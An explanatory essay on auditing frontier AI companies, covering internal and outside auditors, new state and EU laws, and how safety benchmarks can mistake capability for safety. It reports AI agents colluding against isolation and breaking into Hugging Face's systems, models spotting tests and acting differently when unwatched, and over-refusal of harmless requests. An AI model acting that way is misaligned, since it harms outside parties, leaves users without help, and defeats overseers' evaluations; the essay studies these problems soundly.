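Employees at the same company can see very different things. An engineer who can open the training code, for example, may never see the board papers that a company lawyer reads. A pledge to give evaluators access comparable to an employee's could therefore mean access to whatever the safety team can see, or only to what a new recruit could see, and the two posts don't specify which.

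If Anthropic gives evaluators permanent access to everything its safety staff can see, the arrangement would have some features of AAL-3. But auditors at that level can examine any area they choose, and someone other than the company pays them. Neither post promises this. The White House Accord later that month also called for an outside auditor. OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November, though thezvi argues in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that the agreements fall well short of what Altman had promised.

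### What METR added after the Hugging Face incident

An outside inquiry earlier that summer gives some idea of what outsiders can achieve when a company invites them in. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI investigated, and also invited in two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. The three spent six days at OpenAI over three visits and published METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

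The investigators found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated had communicated with one another, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI published its own report, which drew partly on the inquiry. METR didn't see that report before publication or check its claims, so the inquiry doesn't show whether OpenAI's account is accurate. But it gives readers a second account, from people who read the agents' records themselves and questioned nine OpenAI researchers.

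The inquiry also tested whether the evidence was complete. OpenAI first gave the investigators about 285 records of what individual agents had done and thought, which its staff had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After METR pointed out the limits of this selection in its drafts, OpenAI invited the investigators back and gave them a much broader set, bringing the total to about 1,300. The investigators then tried to trace 100 randomly chosen agent messages to the agents that wrote them. From this, they estimated that the agents in their records accounted for well over 95% of the relevant messages. If they had stopped after the first visit, they would have had to describe the incident using evidence the company had selected.

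OpenAI still controlled a lot of the inquiry. It set the dates that the investigators could examine. The two sides agreed on seven questions, including one that OpenAI had asked to add about whether the design of the test contributed to the agents' behaviour. They agreed to leave out three questions that a reader would need answered to know if the same thing could happen again: whether OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the security breach extended, and whether its planned fixes were any good.

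OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report, apart from a general description of the inquiry's scope and terms. METR says that, except where the report notes it, OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions. METR took no payment, but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. It stands by its conclusions, but admits that it wanted companies to keep inviting outsiders in, and that this affected some drafting and editing decisions. These disclosures make the report more believable, but they also show that the investigators had reasons to keep OpenAI happy.

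They also had to have AI agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol do much of the analysis, because there was far too much material for three people to read. Some of the agents in the attack had used the same model. METR didn't notice the model lying, but couldn't rule out that it had given them a misleading picture.

METR had asked for more than this. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wanted outsiders to find out whether bad behaviour could be traced to particular training runs and whether the developer's remedies would address the causes. It thought a full inquiry could take weeks or months. A commenter on the version of the report posted to the forum LessWrong, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, criticised OpenAI for setting very restrictive terms and then taking credit for an independent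 investigation. The commenter wanted outsiders to have the same access and editorial freedom as the US board that investigates plane crashes.

The criticism is fair about the scope, but six days of limited access still produced a public account that OpenAI hadn't written, with a careful list of its weaknesses. The inquiry was close to AAL-1 in length and reliance on what the company provided. It is good evidence that outsiders can add something useful quickly, but it does little to show that they can vouch for a company's safety.

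### The reply from those who prefer internal auditors

Those who prefer internal auditors could point to the same inquiry, because the METR team left before anyone could know whether OpenAI's fixes worked. An internal auditor could have checked in the autumn. Embedding outside evaluators permanently would solve much of this problem, but most outside reviews last weeks or months.

Outsiders also know less about the company. For most of the inquiry, METR's investigators thought a term in the agents' messages referred to a project phase, and they learned on their third visit that it was an agent's name. People who worked with these systems every day might have made the same mistake, since the incident was new to everyone, but they would have had more time to discover it. An outsider who doesn't know that a team keeps a second set of test results won't know to ask for it.

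The risk of leaks may be the most serious objection, because a stolen model could do more harm than an unaudited one. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that found 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. They also describe a case in which someone noticed a weakness during a security review and later used it to access data held by the bank Capital One. The 247 incidents are weak evidence of how risky a review is, because the count leaves out outsiders who had access without causing trouble. But each additional person who can see a company's security arrangements could become the source of a leak.

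A company can reduce the danger by letting reviewers read sensitive documents only in a guarded room, recording which files they open, and giving each reviewer only part of the picture. These precautions also make the audit slower and narrower. A review may also improve security if the reviewer finds a weakness before a thief does. An auditor can often learn enough about a model by testing it on the company's own machines, without being able to take a copy of its weights.

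It is less clear whom employees would trust. Homewood and colleagues warn that staff may censor themselves in front of an outside reviewer, but they also cite research suggesting that employees sometimes tell reviewers about problems they have kept from senior management. A company with both kinds of auditor lets its staff choose which to talk to.

### How the two could use each other's work

The two proposals are compatible. Schuett, who made the case for internal audit, is one of Homewood's co-authors, and Brundage and colleagues say that outside auditing adds to internal safety practices and doesn't replace them. Each kind of auditor could save the other a lot of work, as long as neither accepts the other's conclusions without checking them.

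Suppose Tarnfield's internal auditors spend the spring examining 60 of the company's tests for dangerous abilities and conclude that all of them work. An outside auditor who arrives in August could start with their records and repeat some of the tests. If six of the 60 were faulty, a random sample of 12 would miss all six about a quarter of the time. A sample of 24 would miss them about 4% of the time. The outsider can therefore rely on the internal auditors' work after a moderate amount of checking, and save time for questions the internal auditors are badly placed to answer, such as whether executives pressured them.

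The internal auditors would take over when the outsider leaves. They could follow up each fault until managers had fixed it, add any surprising weakness to the next audit plan, and say when the outside opinion had expired. Brundage and colleagues want audit findings to come with the assumptions they depend on and to lapse when those assumptions fail. Tarnfield's automated check, which verifies that the model on sale is the one staff tested, could alert the outsider as soon as the company changed the model.

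The outside auditor may rely on the same evidence as the internal auditors. If the outsider mostly repeats their findings, the company has paid for a second audit that adds little, and the board may mistake it for confirmation. The outsider's report should state which evidence came from the internal auditors and which the outsider gathered independently.

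## The case for legal duties and public auditors

The terms of an outside audit largely determine whether the auditor gathers new evidence or mostly repeats the company's own work. When audits are voluntary, the company chooses the auditor, decides what the auditor may examine, and often writes the standard. It could hire the firm that asks the fewest questions, limit the audit to its public chatbot, and loosen its safety framework before the auditor arrives. Supporters of legal duties think the law should set these terms instead.

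Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator who wrote one of the state's two new laws on AI auditors, said the public can't expect industry to "simply grade its own homework" (CBS News, *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*). She also has doubts about auditors the companies hire. Evaluators have told her they must be careful because they want the companies to let them back in (Jefferson Public Radio, *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*). She worries that some companies will test their models only to reassure the public, and thinks strong legal requirements can prevent this.

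A law that requires audits must also specify who does them. Government staff could do the audits, the government could appoint private auditors, or companies could keep hiring their own auditors under stricter rules.

### How nine other industries divide the work

*Public vs Private Bodies*, a paper by Stein, Gandhi and colleagues presented at the 2024 AIES conference on AI and ethics, compares nine audit regimes. To choose them, the researchers started with sectors that the United States, the EU and Britain treat as critical infrastructure, kept those with especially fast innovation as measured by patents, and picked a typical product or security system in each. Eight regimes are American and cover civil aircraft, radio devices, medical software, public companies' annual reports, the risk of financial securities, and the cybersecurity of nuclear plants, power grids and government contractors.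 The ninth is the EU's regime for large online platforms.

The researchers estimated how critical audits are in each regime. An audit is more critical if the product could do great harm to outsiders, the risks are poorly understood, the company's claims are expensive to check, and the auditor needs sensitive information. The researchers used rough proxies for these factors, such as the share of relevant international standards still under development. They then looked at who develops the audit methods, who collects the evidence, who judges it, and who checks the auditors.

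Public bodies tended to do more of the auditing when audits were more important and a few companies dominated the market. In nuclear cybersecurity, government staff and the plants' internal auditors both collect evidence, and government staff judge it. Private parties do most of the auditing for radio devices and annual reports, where the potential harm is lower, the information is less sensitive, and a public body would struggle to examine every device or company.

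Stein and colleagues turned this pattern into three steps for deciding who should audit AI companies:

1. Decide whether the audit is critical. If it is, the auditor should be a public body or someone a public body appoints. A company should choose its own auditor only if the risks are well understood and the test is standardised.
2. Ask who has the staff, skills and access, or could build them efficiently, given how many audits there will be.
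3. Choose the kind of auditor that fits both answers.

They conclude that public bodies should be directly involved in tests that need access to a model's inner workings, or that might reveal how to misuse the model for something like a cyberattack. Private auditors under public oversight could check governance and most security, and run standard tests that need only ordinary user access. Public auditors may be more practical for frontier AI than for radio devices because only a few companies build the most capable models.

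Stein and colleagues estimated that a public body would need hundreds of audit staff in a jurisdiction as large as the United States or the EU. They based this on staffing in the other regimes, scaled to an American generative AI industry worth $25 billion in 2024. They acknowledged that the estimate is rough, because the size of an industry doesn't necessarily determine how many audits it needs. They thought collecting evidence about a single threat might take up to a dozen auditors. The public body would also need access to the companies' models and facilities, and to what private auditors learn.

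Governments might eventually need fewer auditors. In aviation and several other industries, public bodies learned from continued access to companies' information and wrote more standardised guidelines. Private auditors could then take over some of the work.

The study shows who audits these industries, but it didn't measure how well the audits work. It assumes that a regime works better when its auditors suit the risks, and nine cases can't establish that. Politics and history also shaped these regimes. The study is more useful for identifying which parts of an AI audit resemble work that governments already do themselves.

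### What the new laws require

Lawmakers have made quite different choices about who audits AI companies and how much the company controls.

| Law | Who audits | Against what | How often | Who sees the report | Does internal audit count? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | A third party that the company hires | The law's rules on safety frameworks and disclosure, including the company's own framework | Every year from 2028 | The state and the public, with redactions | No |
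| California SB 813 | A state-designated private organisation, if a company wants one | Methods the organisation proposes to the state | No set frequency | Not specified for audits; the state gets a yearly report on methods | No |
| California AB 1405 | A registered private auditor | State laws that the company's controls must satisfy | No set frequency | The company | No |
| New York RAISE Act | Nobody is required to | No audit criteria | No audit duty | No audit report | There is no audit duty for it to meet |
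| EU AI Act | The European Commission or experts it appoints | The Act's duties for general-purpose AI | When the Commission sees a need | The Commission | Not as a substitute |

### Illinois requires a yearly audit

The Illinois General Assembly passed the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) with strong support from both parties. The vote was 52 to 5 in the Senate and 110 to 0 in the House, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed the act on 6 July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), describes Illinois as the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers.

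The audit duty applies to developers that train a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. From 1 January 2028, they must publish a safety framework, comply with it, and hire a third party every year to audit their compliance with the section of the Act that contains these duties.

The auditor and the company can't have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's pay can't depend on the result. The auditor must have experience working with people who understand the safety of frontier models. The company must provide all the material the auditor reasonably needs, though it can restrict note-taking and require the auditor to read documents on the company's premises.

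In the report, the auditor must state whether the company substantially complied, explain any material departures, and assess its internal controls in detail, including how the company appoints and empowers the senior staff responsible for them. A company can't use its internal audit team to meet this duty because the auditor must be a third party.

The company keeps a lot of influence over the result because it chooses the auditor and writes the framework. The Act lists ten subjects that the framework must cover, including thresholds for dangerous abilities, but lets the company set those thresholds. If Tarnfield, the invented company from earlier, set its threshold for cyberattacks so high that none of its models came close, an auditor could still find that it had complied with the Act. But it couldn't move the threshold quietly, because a company must publish any material change to its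 framework within 30 days and justify it.

The audit also doesn't cover some of the Act's other duties. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 72 hours, but this rule is in a different section, so the yearly auditor doesn't have to check whether they complied.

Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The state's emergency management agency and attorney general also receive the redacted copy. The company decides what to redact, on grounds such as trade secrets or public safety, and must give its reasons where it safely can. The officials who enforce the law may therefore see no more of the audit report than the public does. However, they receive separate summaries, normally every three months, of the risks from models the company uses internally.

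If a company doesn't have an audit done, the attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. *Frontier AI Auditing* estimated that a moderately thorough audit would cost $1 million or more, so a first penalty could cost a company less than the audit. The fine by itself therefore gives companies little reason to comply, though few would want the attorney general to sue them over a missing safety audit.

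### California regulates the auditors

California has the reverse arrangement, with detailed rules for auditors but no duty to hire one. Governor Gavin Newsom signed both of its laws on 9 September 2026.

The first law (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026) lets private auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks become "independent verification organisations" (IVOs). The state's Government Operations Agency will write the criteria for IVOs and develop procedures for suspending them over problems such as conflicts of interest or poor cybersecurity. Applicants propose the tests and methods they would use. Each IVO will report every year on its methods and on any funding changes that could affect its independence, but it doesn't have to tell the state what it found at any company.

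Sen. Jerry McNerney's office describes his bill as a "voluntary flexible framework", but companies have one legal reason to use it. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, a court can consider that the system was audited under a recognised standard, although the audit doesn't settle the case.

The second law applies to anyone who audits the controls that a company needs to comply with California law. From 2029, these auditors must register with the state. They can't audit their own work or seek a job with the company during the audit (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). They also can't assign anyone to the audit who worked on the same matter at the company in the past 12 months. Licensed accountants can follow their profession's rules instead.

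AB 1405 also requires auditors to list anything in the audit's scope that they didn't assess, and any material gaps in their access. This could prevent a narrow audit from looking thorough. But the auditor gives the report to the company, and AB 1405 doesn't require the company to publish it.

California doesn't require anyone to hire either kind of auditor to develop or sell AI, as Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* points out. The state may therefore have a register of auditors before it has many audits. Illinois requires audits but doesn't license auditors, so the two states' laws would fit together quite well. A state that required audits and licensed auditors would have something close to the private market under public oversight that Stein and colleagues recommend for governance audits.

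### What California's expert group recommended

On 18 September, Newsom ordered the agency to work faster. It must now publish the criteria for IVOs by 1 May 2027 and complete key work on the register by 1 December 2027, according to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight*. The order also convened a group of experts to consider stronger laws. Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”* (2026) lists their questions, including whether the state should make frontier companies embed an IVO on site to conduct regular audits.

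The group's four members were Jason Goldman, a former White House chief digital officer; Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University; Alondra Nelson of the Institute for Advanced Study; and Rob Reich of Stanford University. Newsom released their recommendations on 18 November. The group wants the state to set baseline standards for all AI companies and to require independent testing and verification throughout training, development and deployment, as Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reports.

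The published summaries don't mention a duty to keep evaluators on site. Auditors working from outside a company would find it hard to verify safety during training, so companies might have to let them in for long periods anyway.

The group also recommends that the state license IVOs and revoke the licences of those that lack independence or technical skill. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* adds that the state should consider assigning auditors to companies. Who assigns the auditors may matter more than where they work. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are under "soft pressure" to keep good relationships with the companies so that the work continues. State-assigned auditors would have less reason to worry about offending a company.

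These are only recommendations. The legislature returns on 7 December 2026, and its members can propose bills then.

### New York and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), it follows much the same template as the Illinois law and California's SB 53, a 2025 law that requires frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. But Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* notes that neither the RAISE Act nor SB 53 requires a yearly independent audit. New York can penalise a company for false statements, but officials would have to discover them without an auditor's report.

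The European Union has given a public body, the European Commission, the power to examine models itself. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has also been able to enforce the AI Act's duties for companies that provide general-purpose AI. For models that could cause very large-scale harm, these duties include testing them, reducing the risks, reporting serious incidents and keeping the models secure.

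Under Articles 91 and 92 of the Act, the Commission can demand documents from a company. If these don't show whether the company complies, or if the Commission wants to investigate a very large-scale risk, it can evaluate the model. It can request access to the model and its source code, and appoint independent experts to do the evaluation. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million, far more than any penalty in Illinois.

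Of the powers in the five laws, these come closest to the public role that Stein and colleagues recommend for the most critical tests. But the Commission has no duty to audit each company every year, and it could go years without auditing one whose paperwork looked good. Internal auditors' reports might be useful evidence, and the EU's voluntary Code of Practice calls for some internal assurance, but a favourable report wouldn't stop the Commission from evaluating the model.

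### A board to keep the standards current

Most of these laws rely on audit standards that somebody still has to write. Illinois requires its auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards". Accounting has such standards, but they don't cover how to judge a bioweapons test. AB 1405 requires auditors to use widely recognised industry standards, but only "to the extent appropriate standards are available".

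In *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards* (2024), Manheim, Martin and colleagues proposed filling this gap with a permanent board that would develop audit methods and keep updating them. They argue that publishing more standards instead could do harm, because AI changes quickly and companies would face a growing number of inconsistent documents that they could ignore.

Suppose a fixed standard requires companies to ask each model 500 written questions about dangerous pathogens. A few years later, models can operate laboratory software, and some can tell when they are being tested. A company could still pass an audit by asking the 500 questions. A standing board could withdraw the test, tell auditors what to use instead, and set a date for the change, without the legislature having to pass a new law each time.

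Accounting already has a roughly similar system, in which permanent bodies such as the IAASB revise standards for auditors. But accountants had long experience of financial audits, while an AI board would have to invent some of its methods. Many of the people who understand those methods best work for AI companies. If the board changed its tests too often, nobody could compare one year's results with the last.

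SB 813 gives California's agency part of a board's job. The agency must regularly revise its criteria for IVOs and convene working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. But these criteria are mainly for choosing auditors, and the IVOs propose their own tests. The expert group's baseline standards would bring California closer to having such a board if the state kept revising them.

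### The case against legal duties

The White House prefers to let companies police themselves under the voluntary Accord, and President Trump has rejected calls for new regulation. One advantage is speed. The companies that signed are due to have outside auditors a year before the Illinois duty begins, and they can replace a bad test in weeks, while a legislature might need a year. Legal duties could also slow American companies while foreign competitors carried on as before.

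However, a company that regretted signing the Accord could withdraw. The Accord's early start is a good reason to use voluntary audits now, but a weaker reason to rely on them permanently. Companies could also use the next year to find out which audit methods work before the legal duties begin.

Writing methods into law too early is probably more dangerous than delay. If lawmakers had chosen the tests a few years ago, auditors might now have to spend much of their time on tests that every new model passes. The Illinois law avoids this by leaving methods mostly unspecified, but then two auditors could apply very different standards to the same company. A board would help with this, but only if it included people willing to abandon methods that had stopped working.

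Legal duties can also change how people behave during an audit. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Jefferson Public Radio that organisations tend to do the minimum when an assessment exists only to satisfy the law. Assessors may then find it harder to persuade them to make deeper changes. Bauer-Kahan expects legal duties to make testing more serious. Both could be right, because a law might force a careless company to do more while giving a careful one an excuse to stop at the legal minimum.

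The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) reports the agency's estimate that an earlier version of the bill would cost $5 million to $10 million a year. That would only have paid for a system to enrol auditors and receive complaints about them. Public auditors would cost much more. If a government hired 300 at $122,000 each, the salary Stein and colleagues give for a nuclear cybersecurity analyst, their pay alone would be about $37 million a year. AI specialists would probably cost more.

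The companies can afford audits more easily than the states can. A $1 million audit would cost less than 0.2% of annual revenue for any company covered by the Illinois Act. Illinois will also charge these companies fees to pay for running the Act, and other governments could fund public auditors the same way.

Duplication may be a more serious burden than the fees. Levi and colleagues describe a growing patchwork of state laws, and a safety team might have to give several auditors the same evidence in different formats. California and Illinois have both tried to limit this. Under SB 813, California's agency must accept work done for similar requirements where practicable. Illinois would let a company comply by following a federal law that has equivalent or stricter rules, including independent audits, but no such law exists yet. The Frontier Act, a bill in Congress, would require testing,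 and Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, called for a committee vote on it in September.

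## Whether safety progress can be certified

From 2028, auditors in Illinois will have to state whether a company followed its own safety framework, but not whether its models are becoming safer. Sceptics doubt that any auditor could honestly answer the second question, and some of their best evidence comes from people who test AI systems professionally.

### The sceptics' case

Safety researchers have many benchmarks (sets of test tasks with a scoring method) but haven't agreed on a measure of progress that an auditor could use as a criterion. The review *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) concludes that unstandardised metrics prevent meaningful safety claims. Of the benchmarks it covered, 186 (89%) use fixed test data. It also warns that an improvement is hard to tell from noise when nobody has documented the sources of random variation.

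An improvement can look large and still be due to chance. The safety team described earlier halved the share of harmful answers getting past its filter, from 2% to 1%. If the team tried 1,000 attacks each year, 20 got through in the first year and 10 in the second. If the filter had not improved, chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in ten, so an auditor shouldn't certify the improvement on that evidence. With 10,000 attacks a year and the same percentages, chance would no longer be a plausible explanation.

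Even a precise result may not apply outside the test. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, Alex Mallen of Redwood Research says it is "very difficult to make sure that these results actually tell us much" beyond the test's specific settings. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford University, told NPR that people haven't worked out how to evaluate even the simplest form of AI effectively. She thinks the results become less accurate as evaluators move from a single model to a larger system and then to several agents working together, because each step adds sources of variation.

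Models that recognise tests also make it harder to compare test results from one year to the next, because a better score may only show that the new model is better at spotting tests. The OpenAI researcher Dan Selsam has written that developers are losing the ability to evaluate models when the models believe nobody is watching.

Research is harder still to judge, because its value often shows late. In December 2023, OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems smarter than people, published experiments in which a less powerful model controlled a more powerful one (Kahn's *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (2024) describes the team's work). The value of that research depends partly on whether the method works on systems that nobody had built yet. An auditor in early 2024 could have counted one paper but could not have tested the method on those systems.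 If a company judged its safety team every year by what an auditor could count, the team would have good reason to write more papers, run more tests, and drop slow projects that might fail. This is only a plausible prediction, because hardly anyone has audited a safety team.

A certificate could also make things worse. Apollo Research audits AI systems for deception and dangerous abilities. Its own case for auditing, *Theories of Change for AI Auditing* (2023), warns that audits might do more harm than good if they create false confidence. This could happen by accident if an auditor misjudges how much a test can show, or deliberately if a developer uses an audit to distract from the risks. Companies might also do less safety work of their own because they expect auditors to catch any problems, and then use the auditors as a legal shield after an accident.

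Apollo adds that tests of behaviour can at best prove that a dangerous ability is present, not that it is absent. Once companies know the tests, they may train their models to pass them, directly or indirectly. Even if nobody does, the models that pass every test may include those best at deception.

Apollo still thinks that auditing would do much more good than harm if auditors communicated carefully and improved their methods. It suggests licensing auditors to keep out lax ones. Apollo is itself an auditing organisation and has an interest in concluding that auditing is worthwhile, so its list of dangers is more persuasive than the rest of the document.

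### The safetywashing study

A company's new model may get a higher safety score than the old one because of the safety team's work, or because it is better at tests in general. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tried to find out how often safety benchmarks actually measure general capability. They define "safetywashing" as presenting gains in capability as gains in safety.

Their method had three steps:

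1. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 benchmarks of general ability, such as maths problems, exam questions and common-sense reasoning, and rescaled the scores so that each benchmark had the same average and spread.
2. They used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of scores on which the models differ most. This one combination captured 70.8% of the variation between the models. A model's position on it became its capabilities score.
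3. They ranked the models by capabilities score and by each safety benchmark, and calculated how closely the two rankings matched. A correlation of 100% means the same order, 0% means no relationship, and −100% means the reverse order.

Ren and colleagues counted a correlation below 40% as low. The general benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. Results for the safety benchmarks varied widely. In every row below, a higher benchmark score means a safer model.

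| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | The model recognises everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | It avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | It gives the kind of answers people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | It treats groups of people alike in decisions | 33.2% |
| Human Jailbreaks | It resists prompts that people wrote to defeat its safeguards | −31.4% |
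| Sycophancy | It doesn't just repeat the answer the user wants | −66.8% |
| WMDP (biosecurity) | It lacks knowledge that could help with biological weapons | −87.5% |

"Safetywashing" (Ren et al., 2024) found that scores on around half of the safety benchmarks it examined were closely tied to general capability and training compute. A company could improve its scores on ETHICS or TruthfulQA by training a larger model, without doing any safety work. The same model would probably do worse on WMDP, because it would know more that someone could misuse. A company that published only its ETHICS and TruthfulQA scores could therefore report safety progress while the risk of misuse increased.

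The study also shows how the choice of metric can create progress that didn't happen. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. One common metric, the Brier score, averages the squared gap between the model's confidence and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better. Ren and colleagues split it into two parts:

Brier score = calibration error + average of *p*(1 − *p*)

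Here *p* is how often the model is right at a given level of confidence. Suppose an old model is right 60% of the time and always states 60% confidence, while a new one is right 90% of the time and always states 90%. Both have zero calibration error, but the Brier score falls from 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 to 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. An auditor who used the Brier score to certify better calibration would be certifying better accuracy. Across the chat models, the ranking by Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, compared with 20.1% for a metric that contains only the calibration error.

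A safety benchmark can still be useful if its scores correlate highly with capability. If a model repeats fewer falsehoods, its users benefit, whatever the cause. The correlation matters when a company credits its safety team for the improvement or claims that safety is catching up with capability. Ren and colleagues point out that a low correlation doesn't show that a benchmark is good.

Another limit for anyone auditing a company is that the study covered only published benchmarks, and companies also use tests they don't publish. *Between Rigor and Reality* (2026), a study of people who develop safety benchmarks, reports that industry practitioners conduct safety evaluations without using benchmarks. Some of the developers doubted how meaningful safety benchmarks are, and they often didn't know how anyone was using theirs. Someone would have to check whether a company's private tests are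 any better than the public ones.

### What later studies found

Later work supports the main finding and adds a further problem: safety benchmarks often disagree with one another. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 39 of them about safety. They grouped benchmarks that claim to measure similar things and compared how each one ranked the models. Benchmarks of general ability mostly agreed, but among safety benchmarks with the same label, such as "bias" or "refusal", the correlations were often weak and sometimes close to zero or negative.

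The format of a test sometimes mattered more than its subject. Benchmarks that used an AI model to grade free-form answers tended to agree with one another, even when they were supposed to measure different things. BBQ-accuracy, a widely used score for bias, agreed more closely with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks. One of its questions says that Maria and John often go to the gym together, and asks who is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model might answer "John" because it is biased or because it reasons badly.

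Desai and colleagues don't conclude that the safety benchmarks are badly made. "Bias" may cover several properties that don't necessarily rise and fall together. Either way, an auditor checking a company's claim that its model has become less biased could reach a different conclusion depending on which bias benchmark they pick.

Researchers have found that models which refuse more harmful requests also tend to refuse more harmless ones, so a rising refusal rate alone is a poor sign of progress. Kumari reports in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* that Anthropic made a similar point in a paper of 13 November 2026. A model that refused every question about suicide would score well on refusals but might leave a person in crisis without sympathy or a suggestion of where to get help.

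In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) examined four safety benchmarks for AI agents, using up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025. In one of the benchmarks, R-Judge, models label records of an agent's actions as safe or unsafe. The headline score combines the share of unsafe records that a model catches with the share of its "unsafe" verdicts that are right. Since 52.7% of the records are unsafe, a program that always answers "unsafe" catches all of them and is right 52.7% of the time. Its score is 2 × 0.527 / (1 + 0.527) ≈ 0.69, which is higher than the scores of five of the 21 models with usable results. An auditor could therefore confirm that a score was calculated correctly and still certify a system that cannot tell safe records from unsafe ones.

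The benchmarks also ranked the same models very differently. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, ranked safest of 18 on AgentHarm, which measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes. On R-Judge, it correctly identified only 4% of the harmless records, the worst result of the 18. AgentHarm's main score doesn't distinguish an agent that refuses from one that tries and fails, so a model can look safe because it isn't very good at the task.

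Wang and colleagues also show that small samples can mislead. Across seven models, two of the safety scores had a correlation of −0.64, which looked like a trade-off. Across 18 models, the correlation was +0.02. Tarnfield, the invented company from earlier, releases three major models a year, so it would need years to establish a trend from its own releases.

Some newer evidence is more encouraging. Wang and colleagues found a fairly strong correlation (+0.72) between AgentHarm and a separate test of resistance to jailbreaks, after adjusting for the models' general knowledge. Both tests measure whether a model goes along with harmful requests, so they should agree. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of failures in AI agents, reports that training aimed at safe behaviour reduced agents' vulnerability substantially more than gains in general capability would predict. Safety teams can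 apparently make progress that isn't just a side effect of better models, but it is hard to prove that they have done so in a particular case.

### Which claims an auditor could certify

People who favour auditing can accept nearly all of these objections and reply that the sceptics have picked the hardest claim to certify. The objections apply very unevenly to the three questions, described earlier, that a board might ask an auditor.

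Even when benchmarks disagree, an auditor can check whether a company did the work it promised, because the auditor certifies only that the tests took place, not that they were good.

An auditor can also certify, within limits, that a control works. Evidence can support the claim that "the filter blocked 99% of these 10,000 attacks in March", but not that "the filter protects the public", because next month's attackers may find a new method. Evaluators make the narrower kind of claim. Conrad Stosz of Transluce told NPR that evaluation results are among the industry's best evidence on safety. Mallen doubts what tests show in other areas, but thinks there is now fairly strong evidence that current models don't cheat on tasks in pursuit of some very long-term goal.

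The sceptics are mostly right that an auditor can't certify safety progress, because progress hasn't been defined. The AI Assurance Levels wouldn't help, because they describe how far to trust an auditor's conclusion, and giving the auditor more access wouldn't provide a definition. But an auditor could sometimes compare versions of the same model to certify a smaller claim about what a safety team achieved.

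Suppose last year's Tarnfield model gave harmful answers to 2% of a fixed set of attacks, and this year's gives them to 1%. The company credits a new method of safety training. The auditor asks staff to produce a version of this year's model without the new method and run the same attacks on it. That version gives harmful answers to 1.2%, so most of the improvement came from something else, perhaps the new model's greater capability. The auditor could certify that the method reduced harmful answers from 1.2% to 1% on this test, but ruling out chance would take tens of thousands of attacks.

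Anthropic's November paper recommends this kind of care. According to Kumari, it distinguishes tests that observe how a model behaves from tests that show whether a particular change caused the behaviour. Ren and colleagues mention holding the model constant as one way to avoid safetywashing, but they consider it weak protection because researchers can easily ignore it. An auditor could insist on the practice. That would be expensive for a large model, though staff might only need to repeat the last stages of training. It still wouldn't show that the company's systems had become safer overall.

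### OpenAI's pledge of 20% of its computing power

An auditor would have to settle many questions before looking at any evidence, even for a promise about resources, which seems much easier to certify than a claim about results. The best-known example of such a promise is OpenAI's pledge to devote a fifth of its computing power to alignment.

OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* announced the Superalignment team on 5 July 2023. It said the company was dedicating 20% of the computing power it had "secured to date" to "solving the problem of superintelligence alignment" over the next four years. The team was the company's main bet on basic research, but OpenAI expected many other teams to contribute.

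The team lasted less than a year. Jan Leike, who led it with Ilya Sutskever, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that "sometimes we were struggling for compute" (computing power) and that the research was getting harder to do. OpenAI then disbanded the team. About six people who knew the team's work told Kahn that it never received anything close to 20%, and that OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down its requests for more chips. The sources were anonymous, and OpenAI didn't respond to Kahn's request for comment.

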